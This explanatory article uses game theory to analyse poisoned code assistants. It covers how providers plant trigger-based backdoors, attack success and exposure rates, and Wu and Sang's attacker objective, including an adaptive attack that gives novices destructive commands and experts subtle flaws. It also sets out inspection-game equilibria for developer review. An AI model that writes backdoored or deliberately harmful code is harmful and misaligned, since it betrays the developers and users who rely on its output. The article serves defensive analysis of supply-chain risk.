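# Game-theoretic models of poisoned code assistants: when a malicious provider gains and when developers should trust

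## What is a poisoned code assistant, and why treat it as a game?

A code assistant is a language model that writes or edits program code on request. Some assistants only propose code for a person to read, while others work as agents that also run commands and change files on the developer's machine. A poisoned code assistant is one that somebody has trained or altered to sometimes produce harmful code, while handling most requests as well as any other model. The harmful code may contain a security hole that an attacker can use later, or a command that does damage as soon as it runs.

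Most research on such models is about how an attacker could plant the hidden behaviour and how a defender could find it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, can help answer when a model's publisher gains by poisoning it, and how much a developer should check the model, knowing that the publisher might have poisoned it.

### How a model reaches a developer

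*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) divides the making of an AI agent into steps. A company picks a base model, often from a public repository, gathers examples of the work it wants done, and then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on those examples. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The provider is whoever publishes those weights or serves the model to developers.

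A provider can keep the weights and sell access, or post the weights on a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. The largest hub held more than two million public models by the end of 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs it. Independent developers' models accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Many of these developers adapt and repost models that larger organisations first released.

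*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which an author publishes a model, a second company downloads and fine-tunes it, and end users interact only with that company's service. Those users may never learn whose weights they depend on. The extra training may not remove a backdoor either, since Boisvert and colleagues found that hidden behaviour in a base model could survive a developer's fine-tuning on clean data.

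Eventually, a person reads the assistant's code or a machine runs it. With an agent, a program called the harness executes the model's output on the computer, often with all the user's permissions. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned coding agents, points out that developers cannot inspect weights as they would source code, and that no established procedure certifies a downloaded model as clean. Malware scanners don't help with behaviour that a model learned in training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such behaviour from malicious programs hidden in the model's files, which scanners can look for. The training data might offer a clue, but outsiders rarely see all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of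 its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### The malicious provider and the outsider

Two different people can introduce harmful behaviour into this chain, one by poisoning a dataset and the other by poisoning a model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that both routes can compromise a coding agent.

The outsider attacks through the training data. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes how an attacker can upload bad code to public repositories and inflate their popularity, so that an honest company collects the code and trains a model that learns the behavior the attacker planted. The outsider needs to corrupt only a small share of the data. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) got three code-writing models to produce vulnerable code by corrupting less than 3% of their training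 examples. In the two models that had already received general training, the attack did not change how often the code was correct by a statistically detectable amount, so an honest company would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The malicious provider controls the whole process. It picks the data and the training method, and it can test the finished model, measure how reliably the harmful behaviour appears, and try again if the result is too weak or too obvious. Then it decides whether to publish. The outsider plants poisoned data before the model exists, perhaps months earlier, without knowing which company will collect the data or whether a filter will remove it. An honest firm, unaware of the poisoning, then decides for its own reasons whether to release the model.

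Outsiders and providers have different incentives to poison a model. An outsider weighs the effort of planting data against the chance that it gets through, and plays against the company training the model. For a provider, the choice is between the gain from an attack and the income and reputation that an honest model would earn, and the opponent is the developer, who may or may not check the code. The games here concern the provider, which includes anyone who downloads an honest company's model, poisons it and reposts it under a new name.

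Even a provider has limited control over how its model is used. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who gives up all control once the weights are published, and who cannot choose the victims or the software they use to run the model. A provider that sells access to a model on its own servers has more control, because it can alter or withdraw the model at any time.

### Backdoors, triggers and two rates

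Developers would soon stop using a model that wrote harmful code for everybody. Attackers therefore prefer a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a fixed word or a property of the request, such as the project the code belongs to.

Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, built a harmless example in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada fine-tuned five openly available models to repair security flaws in code, and to add a line that only printed a message when a trigger was present. The trigger was that the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Mada then gave each model 613 requests involving the kernel and 328 involving other software. All five made the correct repair every time, and they added the extra line in every kernel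 request and in none of the others.

Two numbers describe a backdoor like this one. Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, define them for code models in essentially these terms:

- attack success rate = the probability of harmful code, given that the trigger is present;
- exposure rate = the probability of harmful code, given that the trigger is absent.

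If the inert line stands in for harmful code, Mada's models had an attack success rate of 100% and an exposure rate of 0%. However, a model with a true exposure rate of a few tenths of a percent would quite often show no slips in 328 attempts, and a provider whose model answers millions of requests would notice the difference between that rate and zero. AISLE also sells protection against this kind of threat. Still, other groups report attack success rates nearly as high. Syros and colleagues reached 96.2% with coding agents. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, reached up to 95% with code-completion models, whose scores on standard tests of coding ability fell by less than six percentage points.

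The provider gains when attacks succeed, so it wants a high attack success rate. It also wants a low exposure rate, because harmful code that turns up in ordinary use brings no gain and reaches people the provider never meant to attack, who may report it.

### From whether to why

Early research tested whether outsiders could poison a code assistant at all. In 2021 Schuster and colleagues poisoned two code-completion systems so that they recommended insecure options, but the planted examples were visibly insecure, and a standard code scanner could have removed them before training. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried to get past such a scanner. They poisoned 0.2% of the data for fine-tuning a small model and counted a success whenever at least one of ten suggestions was insecure. The undisguised attack succeeded on 41.88% of relevant requests, a disguised version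 on 41.25%, and the most thoroughly hidden version on 20.42%, so only the strictest concealment made the attack much less effective. Counting ten suggestions per request raises these rates, so they are not directly comparable with a rate per answer.

The disguise covered only the training data, so the finished model still wrote code that a scanner would flag. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented CodeBreaker, a system whose insecure code evaded both conventional scanners and language models such as GPT-4. They noted that the method would also suit an attacker who controls the model, but they studied an outside attacker, whose task they considered harder.

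All of these studies took the attacker's motive as given, which is reasonable for testing a defence but doesn't explain who would mount such an attack. Wu and Sang began to address that question in 2024 by specifying what a malicious party would want to maximise and presenting it as a game. Later studies describe the provider's position in more detail. Tran and colleagues objected that many earlier attacks were costly and impractical because they relied on somebody slipping the trigger into the developer's request. Their own attacker publishes a model on a hub, advertises it as secure and waits for developers to use it. Syros and colleagues found that a poisoned model can score higher on standard tests than the clean model it came from, which gives developers a reason to choose it.

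Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to building a poisoned code assistant. Schneier's (2025) *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* drew attention to BadSeek, an openly available model that one person trained over a weekend to put backdoors in some of the code it wrote. Mada spent about $30 on computing. Banerjee illustrates a motive with a scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. In it, an intelligence service that used to break into systems one at a time realizes it could target the AI that writes the code for all of them.

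Nobody knows how many providers are malicious. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported that Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use the backdoor method that its own researchers had demonstrated. This is only mildly reassuring, because it covers one method and a backdoor that worked well would be hard to detect.

Even an accurate count of poisoned models would not settle how much code developers should review. If the count were low and developers stopped reviewing code as a result, attacks would go undetected more often, and attackers would gain more from poisoning than they did when the count was made. Game theory is designed for problems like this, in which the risk and the precautions depend on each other.

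### The game in one table

A game has players, strategies and payoffs. The players here are a provider and a developer. A strategy is a plan of action, and in the simplest version each player has two. The provider either poisons the model or doesn't, and the developer either reviews the code the model writes or accepts it unread. A payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for a player overall.

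For the developer, let *b* be the benefit from using the model, *L* the loss from harmful code that gets through, *c* the cost of review and *d* the chance that a review catches harmful code. For the provider, let *g* be the gain from an undetected attack and *F* the penalty for being caught. The provider's payoffs are measured relative to honest business, so acting honestly has a payoff of zero.

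| | Developer reviews | Developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider poisons** | Provider: (1 − *d*)*g* − *dF*<br>Developer: *b* − *c* − (1 − *d*)*L* | Provider: *g*<br>Developer: *b* − *L* |
| **Provider behaves** | Provider: 0<br>Developer: *b* − *c* | Provider: 0<br>Developer: *b* |

This is an inspection game, a standard model in which one side may cheat and the other may spend resources to check. Applying it to code assistants is an illustration that does not come from a published study. The illustration assumes that a poisoned model produces harmful code during the round, and that a developer who catches the code repairs it and keeps the benefit. With invented values of *b* = 10, *L* = 100, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, a developer who accepts a poisoned model's code ends up at −90. One who reviews it averages −42, which is still a loss because half of the harmful code gets past the review.

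Nobody has measured most of these quantities. A provider who works for a government may care little about any penalty from a court or a hub. The table can represent such a provider with a large *g* and a small *F*, but it doesn't show how many such providers exist.

The provider moves first, but the developer chooses without seeing that move, so the table can treat the two choices as simultaneous. The provider's knowledge of its own model is private information, meaning something relevant that one player knows and another does not. It may be that any provider would poison its model if it gained from doing so, and the developer cannot see what this one did. Or most providers would never do it and a few certainly would, and the developer cannot tell which kind this one is. The table describes the first case. Modeling the second case also requires the probability, before any evidence comes in,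 that a provider is malicious.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Most people would hope for the bottom right cell, where the provider is honest and the developer trusts it. That cell is not an equilibrium if *g* is above zero, because the provider could gain *g* by switching to poisoning while the developer kept accepting.

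Players can also choose at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. For example, a company might review a randomly chosen third of its assistant's changes. The provider's probability can also be read as the share of poisoned models across a large population of providers, none of whom needs to choose at random. For a wide range of payoffs, the inspection game has equilibria only in mixed strategies.

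## What does the first published model of this game say?

In August 2024 Wu and Sang posted the first published model of how a malicious party would use a code assistant, and in 2025 they published a version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. The formulas and results here are from the 2024 version. The game has an attacker, who trains a code model and spreads it, and a victim, who asks the code model for code and may or may not notice when that code is harmful.

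Wu and Sang call this a game-theoretic model. Unlike the inspection game, though, it gives only one side anything to maximise.

### The attacker's objective

The attacker's aim is to

maximise E[ A(s) · (κ − D(s,C)) · T(κ) ]

Here *s* is a piece of code that the model writes, *C* is the skill of the user who receives it, and E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by how probable each case is. Three factors multiply together inside the brackets:

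- A(s) is the threat in the code, or how much damage it could do. A command that wipes a disk would score high and a slightly weak password rule would score low.
- κ − D(s,C) is a margin of safety. D(s,C) is the chance that a user of skill *C* notices the harmful code, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the attacker's tolerance for detection.
- T(κ) is the model's survival time, meaning how long it stays in use before somebody exposes it. An attacker who tolerates more detection can expect a shorter one.

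Suppose the threat is 10, the chance of notice is 0.05, the tolerance is 0.15 and the model lasts 100 days. The margin between the tolerance and the chance of notice is 0.10, so the product is 10 × 0.10 × 100 = 100. If the same code goes to a more careful user, who notices it with probability 0.15, the margin and the product are both zero, however dangerous the code is and however long the model lasts. The units are arbitrary, so the score is useful only for comparing attacks.

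All of these numbers are invented, and Wu and Sang offer no measured ones. They assume how threat and detection behave, and reason from those assumptions.

### Two ways to go unnoticed

For a given tolerance, an attacker can improve the score by making detection less likely. Since D depends on both the code and the user, the attacker can either write code whose harm is too subtle for anyone to notice, or give obviously harmful code only to users who lack the skill to recognise it.

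A made-up example shows how the two combine. A destructive command has a threat of 10, a subtle security flaw has a threat of 3, the tolerance is 0.15, and survival time is ignored.

| Harmful code | Threat | Chance a novice notices | Chance an expert notices | Score with a novice | Score with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −7.50 |
| Subtle flaw | 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

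The attacker does best by giving the destructive command to novices and the subtle flaw to experts. This is the adaptive attack in the paper's title. Something in the user's behaviour triggers the attack, and the code assistant writes more dangerous code for people who seem less able to spot it.

The idea is plausible, and it is the most useful part of the model. An attack that looks reckless when averaged over all users can be quite safe for the attacker if the reckless part reaches only users who are unlikely to notice. But this assumes that the assistant can estimate a user's skill from a request and that skill predicts who will notice. Researchers can test the second assumption, and *Beware EviLLM* (2026) includes a user study of whether programmers' confidence, expertise and academic level affect how well they spot vulnerabilities in an assistant's code.

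The result in the table also depends heavily on the tolerance κ. When κ is below about 0.134, the subtle flaw is the attacker's better choice against novices too, so the attacker has no reason to treat the two groups differently. To use the formula, an attacker would therefore need to know what κ is and where its value comes from.

### What does the attacker choose?

Wu and Sang take the maximum over the users' requests, but the attacker doesn't choose those. Once the model is on a hub, developers ask it for whatever they need, and the attacker can only decide in advance how the model will respond. Read literally, the formula gives the request that would suit the attacker best, which nobody can act on because receiving that request is a matter of luck.

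The natural repair is to have the attacker choose the model with the best average score over the requests that developers will actually make. Each model turns those requests into code in its own way. Tran and colleagues set up their own attacker's problem similarly, with an attacker who chooses the model that maximises the sum of the attack success rate and one minus the exposure rate.

One test on real-world code provides numbers for this version. The model that Tran and colleagues started from wrote code with a certain flaw 3.4% of the time with or without the trigger, so it scores 0.034 + 0.966 = 1. Their poisoned model wrote the flaw in 90.9% of triggered cases and 5.8% of untriggered ones, so it scores 1.85 out of a possible 2. A model poisoned with a fixed phrase as its trigger had nearly the same success rate, 90.5%, but a higher exposure rate, 13.2%, so it scores 1.77.

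This objective has the right variable, but it omits much of what Wu and Sang were trying to capture. It contains no threat, chance of being noticed or survival time. It also weights the two rates equally, which would suit an attacker only if triggered and untriggered requests were about equally common and a missed attack harmed the attacker as much as a stray one.

Requests that contain the trigger may be much rarer than those that don't. Tran and colleagues argue that a phrase chosen by an attacker is unlikely to turn up by itself in code completion, where the prompt consists of a template and whatever the developer has already written. Suppose that one request in a thousand contains the trigger, and that a poisoned model performs as theirs did in the test above. Over 100,000 requests, the model would deliver about 91 intended attacks. It would also write the flaw about 2,400 more times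 than the unpoisoned model for people the attacker had no interest in. The E in Wu and Sang's formula ought to stand for an average over real requests, which would include these unintended cases, but the attack success rate omits them.

### The two meanings of κ

The paper uses κ for two different quantities. In the objective it is a probability of exposure, but in a later equation it is the highest chance of detection that the attacker will accept. Each meaning fits only half the formula.

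If κ is the probability that the model gets exposed, the margin κ − D makes no sense, because it grows with κ and so the attacker scores more per attack by being exposed more often. It is still reasonable under this reading for survival time to depend on κ, since a model that is more likely to be exposed will not last as long.

If κ is a cut-off, the margin makes sense, because it measures how far an attack stays below the level of risk that the attacker finds acceptable, but the formula for survival time does not. If a nervous attacker and a calm one publish identical copies of a poisoned model, users will notice the harmful code equally often in both, so both copies will last equally long. Yet the formula gives the nervous attacker's copy a longer survival time.

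One way to remove the contradiction is to let survival depend on how often users actually notice attacks, and to use the cut-off only to rule attacks out. The attacker would then maximise A(s) · T(D) over attacks with D ≤ κ. This repair is illustrative, and Wu and Sang do not propose it. It still takes the attacker's tolerance for risk as given, though that tolerance should follow from what the attacker stands to gain and lose.

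### The best tolerance depends on an assumed curve

Even if one accepts the formula as written, it does not determine how much detection an attacker should tolerate. The answer changes completely depending on how survival time falls as κ rises, which Wu and Sang never specify. They leave the study of survival time to future work.

If the code and the user are fixed, A and D are constants, and the attacker chooses κ to maximise (κ − D) · T(κ). Raising κ widens the margin but shortens the model's life, so the best value balances these two effects.

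Suppose first that survival falls exponentially, T(κ) = exp(−*a*κ), where a larger *a* means that the model's life shortens faster. The slope of the product is

exp(−*a*κ) · [1 − *a*(κ − D)]

The exponential is never zero, so the slope is zero only when *a*(κ − D) = 1. The best value of κ is therefore κ* = D + 1/*a*, which is 0.15 when D = 0.05 and *a* = 10.

If survival instead falls linearly, T(κ) = 1 − κ, the product becomes (κ − D)(1 − κ). Its slope is 1 + D − 2κ, so the best value is κ* = (1 + D)/2, or 0.525 with the same D of 0.05. The attacker should now tolerate three and a half times as much detection, even though the code and the user are the same.

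A third curve is arguably more realistic. Let κ be the chance that any single use exposes the model, independently of the others. The model then lasts 1/κ uses on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. The product becomes (κ − D)/κ, or 1 − D/κ, which increases with κ. The best tolerance is therefore 1, at which the first use is certain to expose the model.

| Assumed survival curve | Best κ in general | Best κ when D = 0.05 |
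|---|---|---|
| exp(−*a*κ), with *a* = 10 | D + 1/*a* | 0.15 |
| 1 − κ | (1 + D)/2 | 0.525 |
| 1/κ | 1 | 1 |

No sensible attacker would plan for certain exposure on the first use. The model produces this absurd result because the margin increases with κ, even when κ is a probability of exposure. The fault doesn't show with the exponential and straight-line curves because survival falls fast enough at high values of κ.

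The best tolerance also varies within one family of curves. In the exponential case, it is 0.25 if *a* is 5 instead of 10, and 0.07 if *a* is 50. An attacker who assumed the straight line and set κ at 0.525 would get about a ninth of the best possible score if survival really followed the exponential with *a* = 10.

Real survival times would have to come from poisoned models released and later caught in practice. Until there are enough of those to estimate a survival curve, any particular value of κ* depends mostly on the curve its author assumed.

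### Why no equilibrium follows

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that a game is trivial unless every player has at least two strategies, so an attacker with something to maximise is not enough.

The victim in Wu and Sang's model has no strategies or payoffs, only a skill level that, together with the code, determines the chance of detection. The model leaves out the choice of whether to review code, the time and effort reviewing takes, and the loss from harmful code. The attacker's problem therefore belongs to decision theory rather than game theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them. Decision theory takes the chances of different outcomes as given, while in game theory they depend on what other people decide after thinking about what you will do.

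Wu and Sang's formula is an attacker's objective, which could become one part of a game. Maximising it over κ solves only the attacker's decision problem and can't yield an equilibrium, because the victim has no strategy to choose.

This matters because developers can react. Suppose, with the exponential curve and *a* = 10, that developers hear about poisoned models and review code more carefully, raising the chance of notice from 0.05 to 0.30. The attacker's best tolerance rises from 0.15 to 0.40, but the best achievable score falls by about 92%. Some attackers might then give up, and developers might relax again. The formula cannot show where this ends or whether the extra review was worth the effort for developers. That would require payoffs for the developer, which the inspection game includes.

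The formula also leaves out the attacker's alternatives to attacking. A provider who publishes an honest model does no harm, so both A and the whole product are zero. Setting κ slightly above D gives a positive score to any attack whose chance of being noticed is below 1. Poisoning therefore always scores higher than honesty, regardless of what the provider could earn from honest business or the penalty for being caught. The formula can rank attacks for someone who has already decided to attack, but it cannot explain why most providers don't attack.

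Two related papers show that these gaps are not hard to fill. *TrustChain-Review* (2026) models the review of AI-assisted code as a game between a developer, a reviewer and a platform, each with two strategies. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) derives the equilibrium between a seller who may deliver a worse model than the buyer ordered and a buyer who may pay to verify it. Both papers model the potential victim's choices, though neither includes a provider who plants harmful code.

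### What the experiments tested

Wu and Sang also trained poisoned models and present the results as support for their game-theoretic model. They used five openly available code models, ranging in size from 3 to 15 billion parameters, and a training set of 17,997 samples. They tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python programming problems.

They varied the share of poisoned samples in the training data, the length of the harmful code and the number of triggers, all of which affect whether an adaptive attack is feasible. Varying the share shows how much poisoned data the attack needs. Length matters because a more elaborate attack takes more lines, and one wrong line can stop a program from running. The number of triggers matters because a model that treats several kinds of user differently has to learn several triggers without confusing them.

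The experiments show that someone can train such a model. The models tested were small by 2026 standards, but larger size does not seem to protect a model. When Tran and colleagues poisoned a model with 70 billion parameters, it wrote vulnerable code an average of 60 percentage points more often with the trigger than without it.

It is hard to know what success on HumanEval implies for ordinary work, because its problems are self-contained exercises and most professional code belongs to a larger project. Tran and colleagues tested one poisoned model on three kinds of task. In triggered cases, the model wrote code that failed to check its input properly 94.9% of the time on tasks generated by another model, 90.9% on real code that handled the relevant sort of data, and 46.8% on a random sample of real code. For a flaw in database queries, the three figures were 67.2%, 35.3% and 1.0%. Much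 real code never queries a database, so there is often no place to insert such a flaw. An attack success rate therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model, and a rate measured on exercises could be much too high or too low for a particular company's code.

HumanEval tests whether a model's code works, so it gives some idea of how much poisoning lowers a model's quality. The model that Tran and colleagues started from solved 85.4% of the problems, and its five poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. They report an average fall of less than six points, but the worst version lost 11.6. A provider would care about a loss of that size because developers compare scores when they choose a model. Wu and Sang's objective does not reflect this, since a model can have a long survival time and still do no damage because nobody uses it.

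### Fifty samples

Based on its experiments, the paper claims that 50 poisoned samples, about 0.3% of the training data, were enough to plant a backdoor. This held for one of the five models, where the attack succeeded 4.33% of the time.

The 4.33% figure seems to come from ten runs on each of the 164 problems, since 71 successes in 1,640 runs would give that rate. One run per problem doesn't fit, because seven successes would be 4.27% and eight would be 4.88%. The paper mentions 1,000 runs, but no whole number of successes in 1,000 gives 4.33% either. If there were ten runs per problem, the evidence is weaker than 1,640 independent runs would provide, because repeated attempts at the same problem tend to have similar results.

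An attacker may still benefit from a rate of 4.33%. At that rate, about 43 of every thousand triggered requests return harmful code, and an intelligence service may need only one. Whether the rate is high enough depends on how much the attacker gains from each attack and how often the trigger occurs, neither of which the experiment measured.

Being able to plant a backdoor with few poisoned samples matters mainly to an outsider, because a provider controls the training data and has no reason to limit the number. Tran and colleagues, whose attacker is a provider, used equal numbers of poisoned and harmless samples to plant the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues later studied the minimum amount of poisoned data needed when developers train agents on data from other people. For a malicious provider, the results at higher shares of poisoned data are more relevant.

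### Zero exposures in 164 trials

A provider would be more interested in the exposure rate. Some cases in Wu and Sang's tests had no exposures in 164 trials, but 164 trials are too few to show that the rate is zero.

The reasoning is short. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no exposures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* makes a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate that remains possible satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, worked out this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a side effect. The solution is

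*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 164 trials, it is 1.8%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial produced no harm, and the same applies to a small test of a backdoor.

An exposure rate of 1.8% would be disastrous for the attacker, because a team that made 100 ordinary requests would have an 84% chance of receiving harmful code at least once, and a popular model would produce it every day. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand, a provider would need about 3,000 clean trials. The 328 clean requests in Mada's Linux kernel demonstration lower the upper bound only to 0.9%. A careful attacker can reduce this uncertainty by running as many trials as it likes before release, but the uncertainty still limits what outsiders can conclude from published results about how long such a model would go unnoticed.

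The bound also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones developers will make. A model that behaves perfectly on 164 exercises may still misbehave on a kind of request the exercises don't include, and no formula can correct for that.

An exposure does not always reveal that a model is poisoned, because unpoisoned models write insecure code too. An exposure rate therefore means little without the rate for an unpoisoned model to compare it with. In Tran and colleagues' real-world test, the rates were 5.8% for the poisoned model and 3.4% for the unpoisoned one, a gap that an individual developer would be unlikely to notice. When the trigger was absent, their poisoned model wrote a flaw that lets outsiders reach files they should not see in only 12.8% of generated tasks, compared with 29.3% for the original model. But even one destructive command would be hard to explain as an ordinary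 mistake, because there is no reason for an unpoisoned model to write one.

D(s,C) should capture the difference between a suspicious command and an ordinary-looking mistake, and that difference depends on the people reading the code. Wu and Sang's experiments had no such readers. They measured how often models wrote harmful code, but not how often users would notice it, how long a poisoned model would stay in use, or what developers would do once they suspected one.

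## What happens when the developer also chooses?

Unlike the victim in Wu and Sang's model, the developer in the inspection game decides whether to look for harmful code. Looking reduces the developer's payoff by *c*. The solution below uses invented numbers for illustration.

### Solving the game

Poisoning is profitable when developers accept all code without review. Once poisoning is common, developers do better to review, and once they review everything, poisoning loses money and providers stop poisoning. Review then finds nothing, so developers stop reviewing, and poisoning becomes profitable again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides have to randomize.

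A player is willing to randomize between two options only if both have the same expected payoff. The provider's poisoning rate must therefore make the developer indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing, and the developer's review rate must make the provider indifferent between poisoning and not poisoning.

Let *q* be the probability that the provider poisons. A developer who accepts the code unread gets *b* − *qL* on average. One who reviews pays *c* and stops a share *d* of the harmful code, which leaves *b* − *c* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. The two are equal when *c* = *q*·*d*·*L*, so

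*q** = *c*/(*dL*)

Now let *r* be the probability that the developer reviews. An attack fails with probability *r*·*d*, and a failure costs the provider both the gain *g* and the penalty *F*. Poisoning therefore earns *g* − *r*·*d*·(*g* + *F*) on average, while honesty earns zero. The two are equal when *g* = *r*·*d*·(*g* + *F*), so

*r** = *g*/(*d*(*g* + *F*))

If *c* = 1, *L* = 100, *d* = 0.5, *g* = 10 and *F* = 40, then *q** is 1/50, or 2%, and *r** is 10/25, or 40%. The developer catches half of the harmful code they review, so only a fifth of attacks fail, and harmful code gets through 1.6% of the time.

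The developer's net gain is *b* − *c*/*d*, which here is *b* − 2. Harmful code accounts for 1.6 of that 2, and review accounts for 0.4. The model is worth using only if *b* is above 2. If *b* were 1.5, a developer would drop the model rather than review its code. Without review, nothing deters the provider from poisoning the model, so developers expect poisoned code and avoid the model, even though an honest one would be worth 1.5 to each of them.

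### Why a larger penalty changes so little

The formula for poisoning contains only the developer's payoffs and the quality of review, while the provider's gain and penalty appear only in the formula for review. Changing one quantity at a time therefore gives odd results.

| Change | Models poisoned | Code reviewed | Harmful code gets through | Developer nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 40% | 1.6% | *b* − 2 |
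| Penalty rises from 40 to 90 | 2% | 20% | 1.8% | *b* − 2 |
| Provider's gain rises from 10 to 20 | 2% | 67% | 1.3% | *b* − 2 |
| Review cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1% | 40% | 0.8% | *b* − 1 |
| Chance of a catch rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.25% | 25% | 1.0% | *b* − 1.25 |

More than doubling the penalty halves the review rate but leaves the poisoning rate unchanged, so slightly more harmful code gets through. If providers reacted to the penalty by poisoning less, developers would no longer find review worthwhile and would stop, and providers would then gain from poisoning again. Cheaper or better review does lower the poisoning rate, because developers then find review worthwhile even when poisoned models are rarer.

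Political scientists know this result from the study of crime. Tsebelis (1990) modelled crime as a game between criminals and the police and concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, a more severe penalty has no effect on crime at equilibrium. Turocy and von Stengel, in an article on game theory for the *Encyclopedia of Information Systems*, analyse a case closer to software, in which a vendor may inspect customers who are tempted to break their licence. With their payoffs, the vendor inspects 10% of the time and customers cheat 20% of the time. A heavier penalty makes the vendor inspect less often but doesn't change how often customers cheat.

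People in laboratories don't behave quite like this. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 participants played for money. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. Stealing gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the harsher punishment should have cut inspection from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In the experiment, inspection fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker suggest that people are not calculating enough to base their choices entirely on the other side's payoffs.

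Another experiment casts doubt on whether checkers relax at all. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) assigned 675 people to groups in which one member could take money meant for a charity and another monitored at their own expense. When a participant rather than a computer had set the penalty, monitors checked more closely at higher penalties. The potential takers didn't expect this and estimated about the same chance of detection at every penalty. The monitors were protecting a charity's money rather than their own, which may have made them more eager to check than a developer with a deadline.

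A larger penalty would probably deter some poisoning by real providers, so the claim that penalties have no effect is likely too strong. Some of that benefit is lost if developers respond by checking less. They would also have trouble judging how much less to check, because they may never find out that a model was poisoned, whereas Rauhut and Junker's inspectors learned after every round whether their partner had stolen.

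An indifferent player has no reason to stick to exactly 2% or 40%, so it is unclear what the equilibrium predicts. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, objects that mixed strategies don't settle how rational players will act. Turocy and von Stengel interpret the equilibrium in terms of large populations. If inspectors check too often, cheating declines and checking becomes less worthwhile, and over time the average rates come close to the equilibrium ones.

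The averages can hide large swings, though. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same game to two language models, one that solves programming problems and one that audits the solutions. The game has a single mixed equilibrium, but players who adjust gradually are not, in general, drawn towards it. The researchers therefore kept changing the rewards during training, which reduced made-up solutions on programming tests by up to 52%. Nobody sets the rewards for both a malicious provider and its users, so poisoning and review could rise and fall in turn, with a few years of alarm followed by a few years of complacency.

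### When review cannot deter

The review rate can't exceed 100%, but the formula for *r** gives a number above 1 if *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *F*). In that case, the provider gains from poisoning even when developers review every line. With *g* = 10 and *F* = 40, the threshold is 0.2. At *d* = 0.1, a provider whose code is always reviewed still earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 from poisoning. Every provider then poisons, every developer who uses the model reviews its code, and the developer nets *b* − 91.

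Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a country that might break an arms-control treaty. In his basic version, inspection has no explicit cost, so the country always complies once detection is good enough. In the developer's game, review has a cost, so above the threshold the probability of poisoning falls to *c*/(*dL*), which is small but never zero.

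Penalties matter a great deal near the threshold. With *d* still at 0.1, raising the penalty *F* from 40 to 190 lowers the threshold to 0.05. Developers then review half the code, and poisoning falls from 100% to 10%. The penalty paradox holds only while review is already good enough to deter poisoning.

It also assumes that developers can review as much as they like. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) treat scarce inspection resources as one of the field's main problems in their survey, *Inspection Games*. With *d* = 0.5 again, suppose a team has time to read only 15% of what its assistant writes. At the original penalty, the team would have to review 40% to deter poisoning, so every provider poisons. At a penalty of 190, it needs to review only 10%, which it can manage, and poisoning drops to 2%. Stiffer penalties could therefore be very useful to a team with far more generated code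 than it can review.

### Unknown payoffs and false alarms

The equations assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain. But a developer doesn't know a stranger's *g*, and a provider can only guess at *c*. This matters less than one might expect. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) assumed that the police and the public had incomplete information about each other, and again found that penalties changed the behaviour of the police but not the amount of crime.

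Suppose code assistant providers differ in how much they would gain from poisoning their models, and developers know only the distribution of those gains. The providers with the most to gain poison their models, and in equilibrium developers review code just often enough to keep these providers at 2% of the total. If penalties rise for every provider, fewer of them poison their models, so developers can review less until the share returns to 2%.

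The argument fails if too few or too many providers are tempted. If only 1% of providers would ever poison a model, review is never worthwhile, so developers accept everything and all of that 1% attack. If 5% would poison a model even under full review, perhaps because a government protects them from any penalty, developers review everything and 5% of models are still poisoned. In both cases, the rate of poisoning depends on how many such providers exist.

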